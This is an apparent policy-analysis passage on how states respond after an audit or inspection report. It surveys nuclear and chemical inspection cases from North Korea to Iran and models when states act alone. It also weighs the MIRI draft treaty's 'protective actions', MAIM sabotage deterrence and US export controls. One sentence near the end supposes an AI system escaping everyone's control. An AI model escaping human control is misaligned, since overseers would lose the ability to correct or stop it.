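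A stronger defence of the accord is that a stricter one might have had no signatories. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He probably would not have signed an accord with a regulator and fines, and some of the companies might have refused too. Without an accord, some companies might not have hired an external auditor at all. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

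The same reasoning applies between states. The IAEA Statute could enter into force only after 18 countries had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Vague terms such as "a reasonable time", which governments still use seventy years later, can make it easier for rivals to join the same organisation, because each can hope the Board will interpret them in its favour.

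But governments that sign a vague text only postpone their disagreement. Before anyone has broken the rules, each side has some reason to want a fair procedure, since it might be the accuser or the accused. After a report names a violator, everyone knows who would benefit from a short deadline and who from a long one. If the United States and China could not agree on a deadline while drafting the treaty, they would find it even harder once one of them needed more time to finish a training run.

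## What followed first reports in nuclear and chemical inspections

No compute auditor has reached the stage where governments must decide how to respond to a report. Weapons inspectors reached it in North Korea, South Africa, Iraq, Syria and Iran, where they worked under a written mandate and reported what they found.

### North Korea, 1992–1994

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. It then had 18 months to bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force, but took until April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, and IAEA inspectors had to check whether that report was correct and complete.

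According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Separation also produces liquid waste, and laboratories can compare the isotopes (lighter and heavier forms of an element) in the plutonium and the waste to test whether both came from the same operation. From July 1992, the results conflicted with North Korea's account. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then its Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. There should therefore be undeclared waste that matched the plutonium, and undeclared plutonium that matched the waste. The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

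Blix said that errors in such reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. North Korea gave an innocent explanation for part of the mismatch in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995), saying its scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank.

The inspectors looked for nuclear waste because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram creates about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite images showed two likely storage sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. One looked like a one-storey building, but images taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. North Korea was covering the other site with earth and planting trees on it.

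Under the inspection agreement, the IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of additional sites if a state's explanations were inadequate. If the state refused, the IAEA's Board could declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it. If the IAEA still could not verify that no material had gone into weapons, the Board could report this to the UN Security Council. The agreement did not specify what the Council should do, and the NPT allowed any member to leave with three months' notice.

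Blix requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Board backed him on 25 February and told him to report again within a month. Fischer writes that the Board gave North Korea three months to comply, but the IAEA's report mentions no such period. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found the country in non-compliance on 1 April, 332 days after the initial report.

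The Security Council took another 40 days to respond, and then only called on North Korea to comply. American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it took effect, but the inspectors still could not visit the two sites. In May 1994, North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor so hastily that the inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium it had made. The Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. When the United States proposed UN sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war.

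Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and his visit led to a bilateral deal, the Agreed Framework, in October 1994. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for oil and two new reactors. It would not have to open the two suspect sites until much of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five years. In his view, the United States had decided it could accept uncertainty about past plutonium production but not further production.

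Nine hundred days after North Korea's initial report, nobody had established whether it was true, and according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency never managed to verify it. The freeze on plutonium production lasted eight years and ended after the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had acknowledged a separate programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and announced a nuclear test in October 2006. The deal therefore delayed plutonium production but did not settle the original finding.

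### South Africa, 1991–1993

South Africa built six nuclear devices and dismantled them before its inspection agreement took effect in September 1991. It did not mention the weapons programme in the initial report it submitted that October, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement*. The IAEA's General Conference had asked the Director General to verify that the inventory was complete and to report in a year, but it did not say what should happen after that.

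The first finding came on 4 September 1992, 310 days after South Africa's declaration. The inspectors found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but they could not reconcile the figures for uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, at either of two enrichment plants. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) gives a likely reason. Plant staff had measured the enriched uranium fairly well but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium left over, which they considered almost worthless. South Africa's agreement required it to keep only five years of records, but it had kept them back to the mid-1970s. These records, which included electricity use, were consistent with the amount of enriched uranium it had declared.

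The inspectors also visited a military target range in the Kalahari Desert and found no evidence of nuclear tests there. South Africa had never carried out a test, but it had dug two shafts at the range for that purpose.

After receiving the report, the General Conference asked South Africa to keep cooperating and the Director General to report again the next year. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the former weapons programme. Two IAEA inspectors who were already in the country to follow up on the inventory visited the main weapons facilities the next day. The inspectors later examined thousands of operating records and watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

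According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), inspectors concluded in September 1993, just over a year after the first report, that the amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. They had given lower priority to the discrepancy at the other plant, which made uranium for power stations, and had not yet resolved it.

North Korea and South Africa both had unexplained figures in 1992, and the main difference was how much access they gave inspectors. Cooperating was easier for South Africa because it had already given up what it would otherwise have needed to hide. It was also less open than it seemed. It concealed the history of its programme for 17 months and finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors could still account for the bomb material because the operating records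 had survived.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. On 8 November 2002, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) set up a stricter inspection regime and gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. All 15 members voted for it.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq accepts the resolution | 7 days after notification | Accepted on 13 November |
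| Inspections resume | 45 days (23 December) | Resumed on 27 November |
| Iraq declares its weapons programmes | 30 days (8 December) | Submitted on 7 December |
| Inspectors update the Council | 60 days after inspections resume | Reported on 27 January 2003 |
| The Council meets if inspectors report obstruction or false statements | Immediately | Members disagreed over whether it also had to vote |
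| The Council decides whether to authorise force | None | No decision |

In their first assessment, on 19 December, the inspectors told the Council that Iraq's declaration contained little new information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. In their report of 27 January, Blix, who now led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, said that Iraq had cooperated fairly well on access but did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Iraq had not accounted for some of the chemical and biological agents it had made before 1991. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and asked for a few more months.

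The resolution was less clear about what should follow. False statements combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach", which the inspectors would report to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet to consider the situation. The resolution also recalled earlier warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences". The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) repeats that phrase in its summary. The resolution did not specify whether those consequences needed another vote.

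France, Russia and China said when they voted that the resolution did not authorise force automatically. On their reading, the Council had to consider any breach so that it could decide what to do. The American ambassador agreed that there were no "hidden triggers", but said the resolution would not stop any state from acting if the Council failed to. The United States and Britain later argued that the Council only had to meet, because a breach would revive the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force against Iraq. British government lawyers were less sure in private. On 7 March 2003, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised that a further resolution was the safest legal course, but that there was a reasonable case for acting without one. Ten days later, he said publicly that the existing resolutions were enough.

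The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution but withdrew it on 17 March, when they could not get it through the Council. Blix had told the Council on 7 March that the remaining work would take months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began on 20 March, 132 days after Resolution 1441 and 52 days after the January report.

The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. Iraq had apparently destroyed them in 1991 without keeping records that would convince inspectors. The American and British governments had treated missing evidence of destruction as a sign that the weapons still existed.

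The ambiguity probably helped all 15 members to vote yes, because each could keep its own reading. It is much less certain that the ambiguity caused the war, because the Bush administration already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and might have invaded even if the text had expressly required a second vote. But the ambiguity did let the United States and Britain claim the Council's authority for an invasion most of its members had not agreed to.

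### Syria from 2013

In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, set the terms on 27 September in a decision by its Executive Council. Syria had 30 days to submit a full declaration and until mid-2014 to eliminate its weapons.

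Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships took the last of them out of the country in June 2014. OPCW staff had already found gaps in the declaration, and in April, six months after Syria submitted it, the organisation had formed a special team to resolve them. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but by 2024 the team had closed only seven of the 26 issues it had raised.

In Resolution 2118, passed on the same day as the OPCW's decision, the Security Council said it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if Syria failed to comply. Chapter VII allows sanctions and force. But the resolution named no specific measures, so the Council would have to vote again to impose any. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's use of chemical weapons.

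The OPCW could act without the Security Council, but it moved slowly. In July 2020, its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve the open issues and declare the facilities used for three attacks in 2017. Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021, seven and a half years after the original declaration, the conference of member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria still did not disclose the rest of its programme. The OPCW got better cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited its experts in.

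Outside governments did not wait for that process. On 7 April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, another suburb of Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and launched missiles at three sites on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors reached Douma. One target was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had observed no prohibited activity the previous November.

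The OPCW published its final report on Douma on 1 March 2019, almost eleven months after the attack. Its inspectors found reasonable grounds to conclude that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but they had no mandate to identify who was responsible. A separate OPCW team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in January 2023.

Those later findings supported what the three governments had claimed, and a fixed rule to wait would have delayed any response by almost five years. Three days after the attack, Russia had also vetoed a proposal to create a new body that could assign blame. But the governments had no finding from inspectors when they fired, and they could not have undone the strikes if the inspectors had then found no toxic chemical.

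### Iran, 2015–2026

Iran has been inspected under two mandates. Its permanent agreement under the NPT covers all its nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and five other powers added temporary limits, including a cap of 300 kg on its stock of enriched uranium, and gave inspectors wider access. The IAEA confirmed in its first key report under the deal, on 16 January 2016, that Iran had taken the required steps. The UN, the United States and the European Union then lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

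The Iran nuclear deal had the most detailed follow-up procedure of any case here. A party that suspected a violation could take it to a joint commission for 15 days, then to ministers or an advisory board for another 15, with 5 more days for a last review. If that did not resolve the dispute, the party could notify the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not block the return of sanctions. The whole process would take about 65 days.

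The United States did not use this procedure when it left the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. President Trump objected to the deal's terms, especially limits that would expire, so a procedure for judging violations could not resolve his complaint. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

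By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. That stockpile contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its permanent agreement because of undeclared material and activities. The resolution left the next formal step, a report to the Security Council, for a later meeting. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites the next day, and American bombers joined the attack on 22 June.

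An attack on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the finding cannot have prompted the planning. The attack also coincided with the end of a 60-day period that Trump had set for a new nuclear deal. The finding may have affected the timing of the attack or made it easier to justify, but the dates alone do not establish either.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 deal's sanctions procedure, and the UN sanctions returned 30 days later, as designed. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The procedure did not bring inspectors back to the damaged sites, and a second war began on 28 February 2026.

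In June 2026, the IAEA Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium stockpile and access to its nuclear sites, and Iran called the resolution politicised, according to Press TV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026, but The Jerusalem Post dates it to 12 June 2025. On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any measure.

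The IAEA's next report went to member states on 13 November. Iran had told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the United States threatened further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Since June 2025, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), they had never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran disclosed just before the first war.

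The Board discussed the report from 18 November. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, proposed "gradual, technical steps" to let inspectors return. Iran, Russia and China replied in a joint statement that the attacks and threats had to end first and that Iran needed credible assurances they would not resume, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* from Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster allied with Iran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that nothing technical prevented access and that the IAEA had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, quotes their statement and reports Iran's fear that inspectors' information could help its enemies choose targets.

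Iran would have reason to give this explanation whether or not it was hiding something. Its sites have been attacked in two wars, so its fear of helping an enemy find targets is plausible. But a government moving uranium to a secret plant would also want to keep inspectors away. The plant Iran does let them inspect makes electricity from low-enriched Russian fuel.

### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Did the text specify the next step? | Did anyone take it? | Did a state act alone? |
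|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Up to a report to the Security Council | Yes, 332 days after the declaration | Yes. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and the United States later negotiated its own deal |
| South Africa | No, only a first report | The General Conference added a second report, completed a year later | No |
| Iraq | The Council would meet, but the text left open who could authorise force | The Council met but did not agree on a second resolution | Yes. The United States and its allies invaded 52 days after the January report |
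| Syria's declaration | Chapter VII measures, which needed another vote | Vetoes blocked sanctions, and the OPCW suspended Syria's vote after seven and a half years | No, not over the declaration itself |
| Douma | An OPCW report, but no agreed response to it | Yes, after almost eleven months | Yes. Three states launched missiles after seven days |
| Iran's 2015 deal | Yes, with deadlines totalling about 65 days | Not by the United States in 2018, but European states used the sanctions clause in 2025 | Yes. The United States left while the IAEA was reporting compliance |
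| Iran's permanent agreement | A report to the Security Council, with no deadline | Yes, after 454 days | Yes. Israel attacked the day after the finding |

States acted alone in four of the five countries, but that proportion is misleading because most of these cases are well known because they ended in a crisis. In its conclusions for 2024, the IAEA reported no such trouble in 167 states. If North Korea, Iraq and Iran were the only nuclear cases in which a state acted alone, the rate would be below 2%. It would be below 3% if Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor were included.

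The American exit from the 2015 deal shows that a detailed procedure is not enough to stop a state from acting alone. South Africa's case ended well with almost no procedure, so a detailed one is not always necessary. These cases can't show whether clearer texts make unilateral action less likely, because they differ in almost everything, including how badly the accusing states wanted to act and whether the accused had anything to hide. South Africa's cooperation fits both of the rival explanations Dunworth describes for why states keep treaties, immediate self-interest and longer-term concerns such as reputation.

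The nuclear and chemical cases also differ from AI in what inspectors can find afterwards. At Yongbyon, isotope measurements contradicted a declaration about work done two years earlier, and chemists can detect traces of a nerve agent weeks after an attack. A chip holds no lasting trace of its training runs once an operator has deleted the logs and checkpoints, which a data centre could do in minutes. The closest equivalent to those files in the nuclear cases would be South Africa's old operating records.

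Removing the dangerous item is also harder with AI. Syria's 1,300 tonnes of chemicals could be taken out of the country, though it took ships, port equipment and several months. A trained model fits on a portable drive, so an operator who deletes it may have kept a copy. Chips are easier to remove than models, and unlike Iran's enriched uranium, which stays usable in storage, they can't be used without electricity.

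AI training moves faster than most of these procedures did. The 20,000-H100 site from the earlier examples could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 332 days between North Korea's initial report and the non-compliance finding. In the seven days between the Douma attack and the missile strikes, it could perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost five times the MIRI draft's limit.

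## Whether gaps in the mandate lead states and firms to act alone

Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a country from breaking an arms control agreement unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A year later he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) calls that question the fundamental one in arms control compliance.

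Ikle's argument is about the violator, but a missing follow-up step may also lead other states to act alone. Suppose an auditor reports that a state is training a forbidden model, and the mandate makes no one responsible for responding. Each of the other states then has a reason to deal with the danger alone, before the violator finishes the model and copies it. The accused state can predict this, so it has a reason to hurry, hide its chips or strike first.

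The rival view is that states act alone when they think time is short or the council is blocked, regardless of the mandate's wording. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power as a cause of war, and expect AI to make fears of such shifts worse. Governments can't count AI as they count missiles, and tests of what it can do are often wrong, so two rivals might both expect to win a war. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), an adversary might accept a risk of nuclear escalation to stop the United States from gaining a permanent advantage through AI. A well-drafted mandate is unlikely to restrain a government that frightened.

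Each view has some historical support. The resolution on Iraq left open who could authorise force, and the United States took advantage of that gap. But the United States also withdrew from the 2015 Iran deal, even though that deal had a detailed procedure for disputes.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a state has read the report and must either act alone or rely on the agreed procedure. Let *p* be the chance that the breach is real and *L* the loss if nobody stops it. Acting alone stops the breach with probability *s*, and the procedure stops it with probability *r*. Acting alone also imposes a loss *C* on the state.

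If the state relies on the procedure, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. If it acts alone, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + *C*, since it pays *C* even if the accusation was false. Acting alone is therefore better when:

*p*(*s* − *r*)*L* > *C*

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and *s* is 60% throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *C* | *r* | *p*(*s* − *r*)*L* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
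| No report and no procedure | 5% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 3 | Wait |
| Report but no procedure | 50% | 100 | 20 | 0 | 30 | Act alone |
| Report and a fairly good procedure | 50% | 100 | 20 | 40% | 10 | Wait |
| Report, fairly good procedure, much larger feared loss | 50% | 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 100 | Act alone |
| Report, fairly good procedure, cheap unilateral action | 50% | 100 | 5 | 40% | 10 | Act alone |

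The first two rows show why gaps in the mandate matter. As in the earlier example, a single alarm can raise the estimated chance of a real breach from 5% to about 50%, which is enough to make a state act if it has no other recourse. The procedure doesn't have to be very good to prevent this, since at a loss of 100 the state waits once *r* reaches 20%.

In the fourth row, which represents the rival view, the state fears a loss of 1,000 and waits only if the procedure has at least a 56% chance of working, almost as high as the chance that its own attack would succeed. Both views can be right, because a better mandate could restrain a worried government, while a government that expects to lose its independence would wait only if the procedure worked nearly as well as an attack.

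Speed also matters, because *r* is the chance that the council orders an effective remedy multiplied by the chance that the order takes effect in time. If these are 80% and 50%, *r* is 40% and the state waits. If the order would always come too late to stop the breach, *r* is zero and the state acts, even if the council is certain to rule against the violator. The MIRI draft has this problem, since a site with 20,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit within the five days the accused state has to explain itself. The same site would need 146 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a five-day deadline could work well under that limit.

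The formula leaves out the option of trying the procedure first and acting alone if it fails. Suppose *r* is 10%, with *p*, *L* and *C* as in the second row. Acting now gives an expected loss of 40. If the procedure at least reveals whether the breach is real, and the state can still act afterwards with a 60% chance of success, waiting reduces the expected loss to 27. If that later chance has fallen to 20%, waiting gives 45, and the state is better off acting now. The two options are equal when the later chance is about 31%. A weak procedure can therefore be worth trying if someone keeps the situation from changing in the meantime.

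### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

A treaty can also encourage unilateral action by making it easier, as in the table's last row. Article XII of the web version of the MIRI draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, explicitly allows any member state to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The target can be another member or a state that never joined.

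The Executive Council can recommend such actions after finding a violation, but Article XII doesn't require a state to wait for the council. The council reviews the action afterwards, when the data centre may already have been destroyed. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or aimed at the wrong target, it can treat the state that acted like any other violator and, for example, order it to give up chips.

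The article limits protective actions to a last resort, and states should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. States must minimise harm to civilians where practical and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, the acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop, for instance, once the treaty agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended or once the violator has surrendered its chips.

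The duty to try other measures first does not apply in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. If a site can complete a forbidden run in a day and a half, almost any suspicion is time-sensitive. Another article presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, would fall under Article XII. An attack on it would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

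Member states also promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocations and not to retaliate against them. Keeping this promise would reduce the danger that an attack on one data centre leads to war. But the state most likely to retaliate is the target, which would already be suspected of breaking the treaty.

There is still a reasonable argument for the article. Ikle thought that consequences deter violators, and several of the consequences he studied are steps the injured country takes by itself. A state considering a secret training run would have to take into account how every other member might respond, and could not protect itself by winning over the council. The drafters believe that superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, and someone who believes that will accept a higher risk of a mistaken attack. A right to bomb data centres would be absurd for an audit with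 less at stake, such as one that checks whether firms reported their compute correctly.

A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice, and during that time hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. On paper, these rules close the route North Korea took out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they may deter some governments from joining.

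### What international law allows

Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept the use of force against an imminent attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a government that wanted to strike a data centre would have to argue that the finished model would lead to an armed attack too quickly for any later defence to work.

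The closest precedent, Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981, is discouraging. Israel claimed self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions. A state might therefore reasonably expect to break the rule against using force and face consequences it could accept. The treaty's drafters could not simply add a new exception to that rule, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement, and a country that never signed the treaty has not consented to its terms.

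States have more freedom when they don't use force. They may always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending a dialogue or refusing to sell chips the other country has no legal right to buy. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it doesn't require a finding that the other country breached an obligation.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a trade commitment, that a state takes to make a violator comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The response must be proportionate, reversible where possible and free of force, and it must end when the violation does. Some covert cyber operations against a training run might qualify if they caused no physical damage, but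 governments disagree about which cyber operations count as force.

Two of these conditions depend on the audit. A country that has accepted no limit on training breaks no obligation by exceeding it, so other states cannot lawfully take countermeasures in response. And if a state takes countermeasures over an accusation that is false, it has itself broken the law. A reliable finding of breach protects a state from that mistake, so a good audit report can make some unilateral action easier to justify.

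The law of treaties offers an even simpler response. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party's serious breach of an agreement radically changes everyone else's position, any other party may suspend the treaty for itself. Under an agreement to limit training, this would let a rival lawfully start its own large run, and the agreement could collapse within weeks without any use of force.

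### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust its promises, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. The threats would escalate in steps from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to missiles, giving the threatened state chances to back down.

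The idea depends on a state's ability to damage a rival's project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states can do this today, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most labs have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States.

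Critics begin with the red line, the point at which a state would attack a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI improves gradually, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A rival may also be unable to see how far the project has advanced. An attack on AI infrastructure could also bring severe retaliation. The US nuclear posture of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from sabotage.

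Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for others to react, but their critic David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. Their example is that American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. The argument is fair for an attack that everyone would recognise afterwards, but less convincing for a research programme that looks much the same the day before and the day after it crosses the line.

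MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The dangerous act must be impossible without crossing the red line, and states must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must be credibly able and willing to act, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the dangerous act would gain. The threatened state must also respond to incentives. According to the essay, MAIM does poorly on most of these conditions, particularly because sabotage delays a project more than it stops it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

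Sabotage with the same success rate would do little to slow a training run. If it destroyed 11% of the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example, the remaining 17,800 would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 164 days instead of 146. A state that believes it is close to dominating the world would be unlikely to give up because of an 18-day delay. To put more pressure on that state, the attacker would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is far more likely to start a war.

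A co-author of the first RAND critique also doubts that the larger threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The RAND critics had also noted that a threatened state might as well carry on, since it would lose its project by giving in and would lose no more than that if attacked.

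Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it fails to stop the project, because the racing state must spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and rivals learn how determined it is. They add that many of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. That seems right about poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs. But a published doctrine also gives governments a reason to protect their own projects and to prepare attacks they might not otherwise have planned. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining way to stop them.

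An auditor could supply much of what MAIM lacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage could be stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. *Refining MAIM* describes a circular problem in which states would use the threat of attack to demand inspections but need inspections to know when to threaten. An agreed audit would break the circle. It would also suit the essay's preferred solution of drawing red lines earlier, at chip production and large data centres, which outsiders can monitor.

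But the same audit would make sabotage easier, because a register of every chip's location, type and number would show a rival where to strike. If the mandate doesn't specify what happens after a bad report, the rival would have good evidence, exact addresses and no agreed alternative to acting alone. This is the most worrying way that gaps in the mandate could lead to unilateral action, and it gives the auditor another reason to keep the full register from other governments.

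In a RAND paper on a strategy they call "AGI Rideout", Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States rely less on stopping anyone, make its AI infrastructure more resilient, and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. In the model, this lowers *L*, the loss from a rival's breach, and a government that expects to survive the breach has less reason to attack early. Resilience would not help if the danger were an AI system that escapes everyone's control.

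### Export controls

States already use a much less dramatic unilateral tool, export controls. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a rule on remote access to advanced chips that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 16 November 2026. Earlier controls largely covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could rent computing power in a third country. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another restricted country. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting the work among several small sites.

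The threshold is about 750 H100s. That many chips would be far too few for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but at 40% utilisation they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days.

The rule also specifies what happens when someone refuses to cooperate and how long a company has to comply, which most audit texts leave open. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department can also respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

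The United States could write these terms alone because it didn't have to negotiate them with China. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to close a route around existing restrictions. No auditor had reported a breach, and China had no agreement with the United States to breach. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia days before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The timing suggests that these events prompted the rule. According to The Vanguard USA, the rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because the government considers the risk of diversion there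 higher than normal.

The example supports the rival view, since Washington acted alone on a suspicion and would probably have done so under any mandate. It also helps explain why states choose this tool. The government that controls the supply loses little by using it, the measure is lawful retorsion, and officials can reverse it. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the government can relax the rule without rewriting it.

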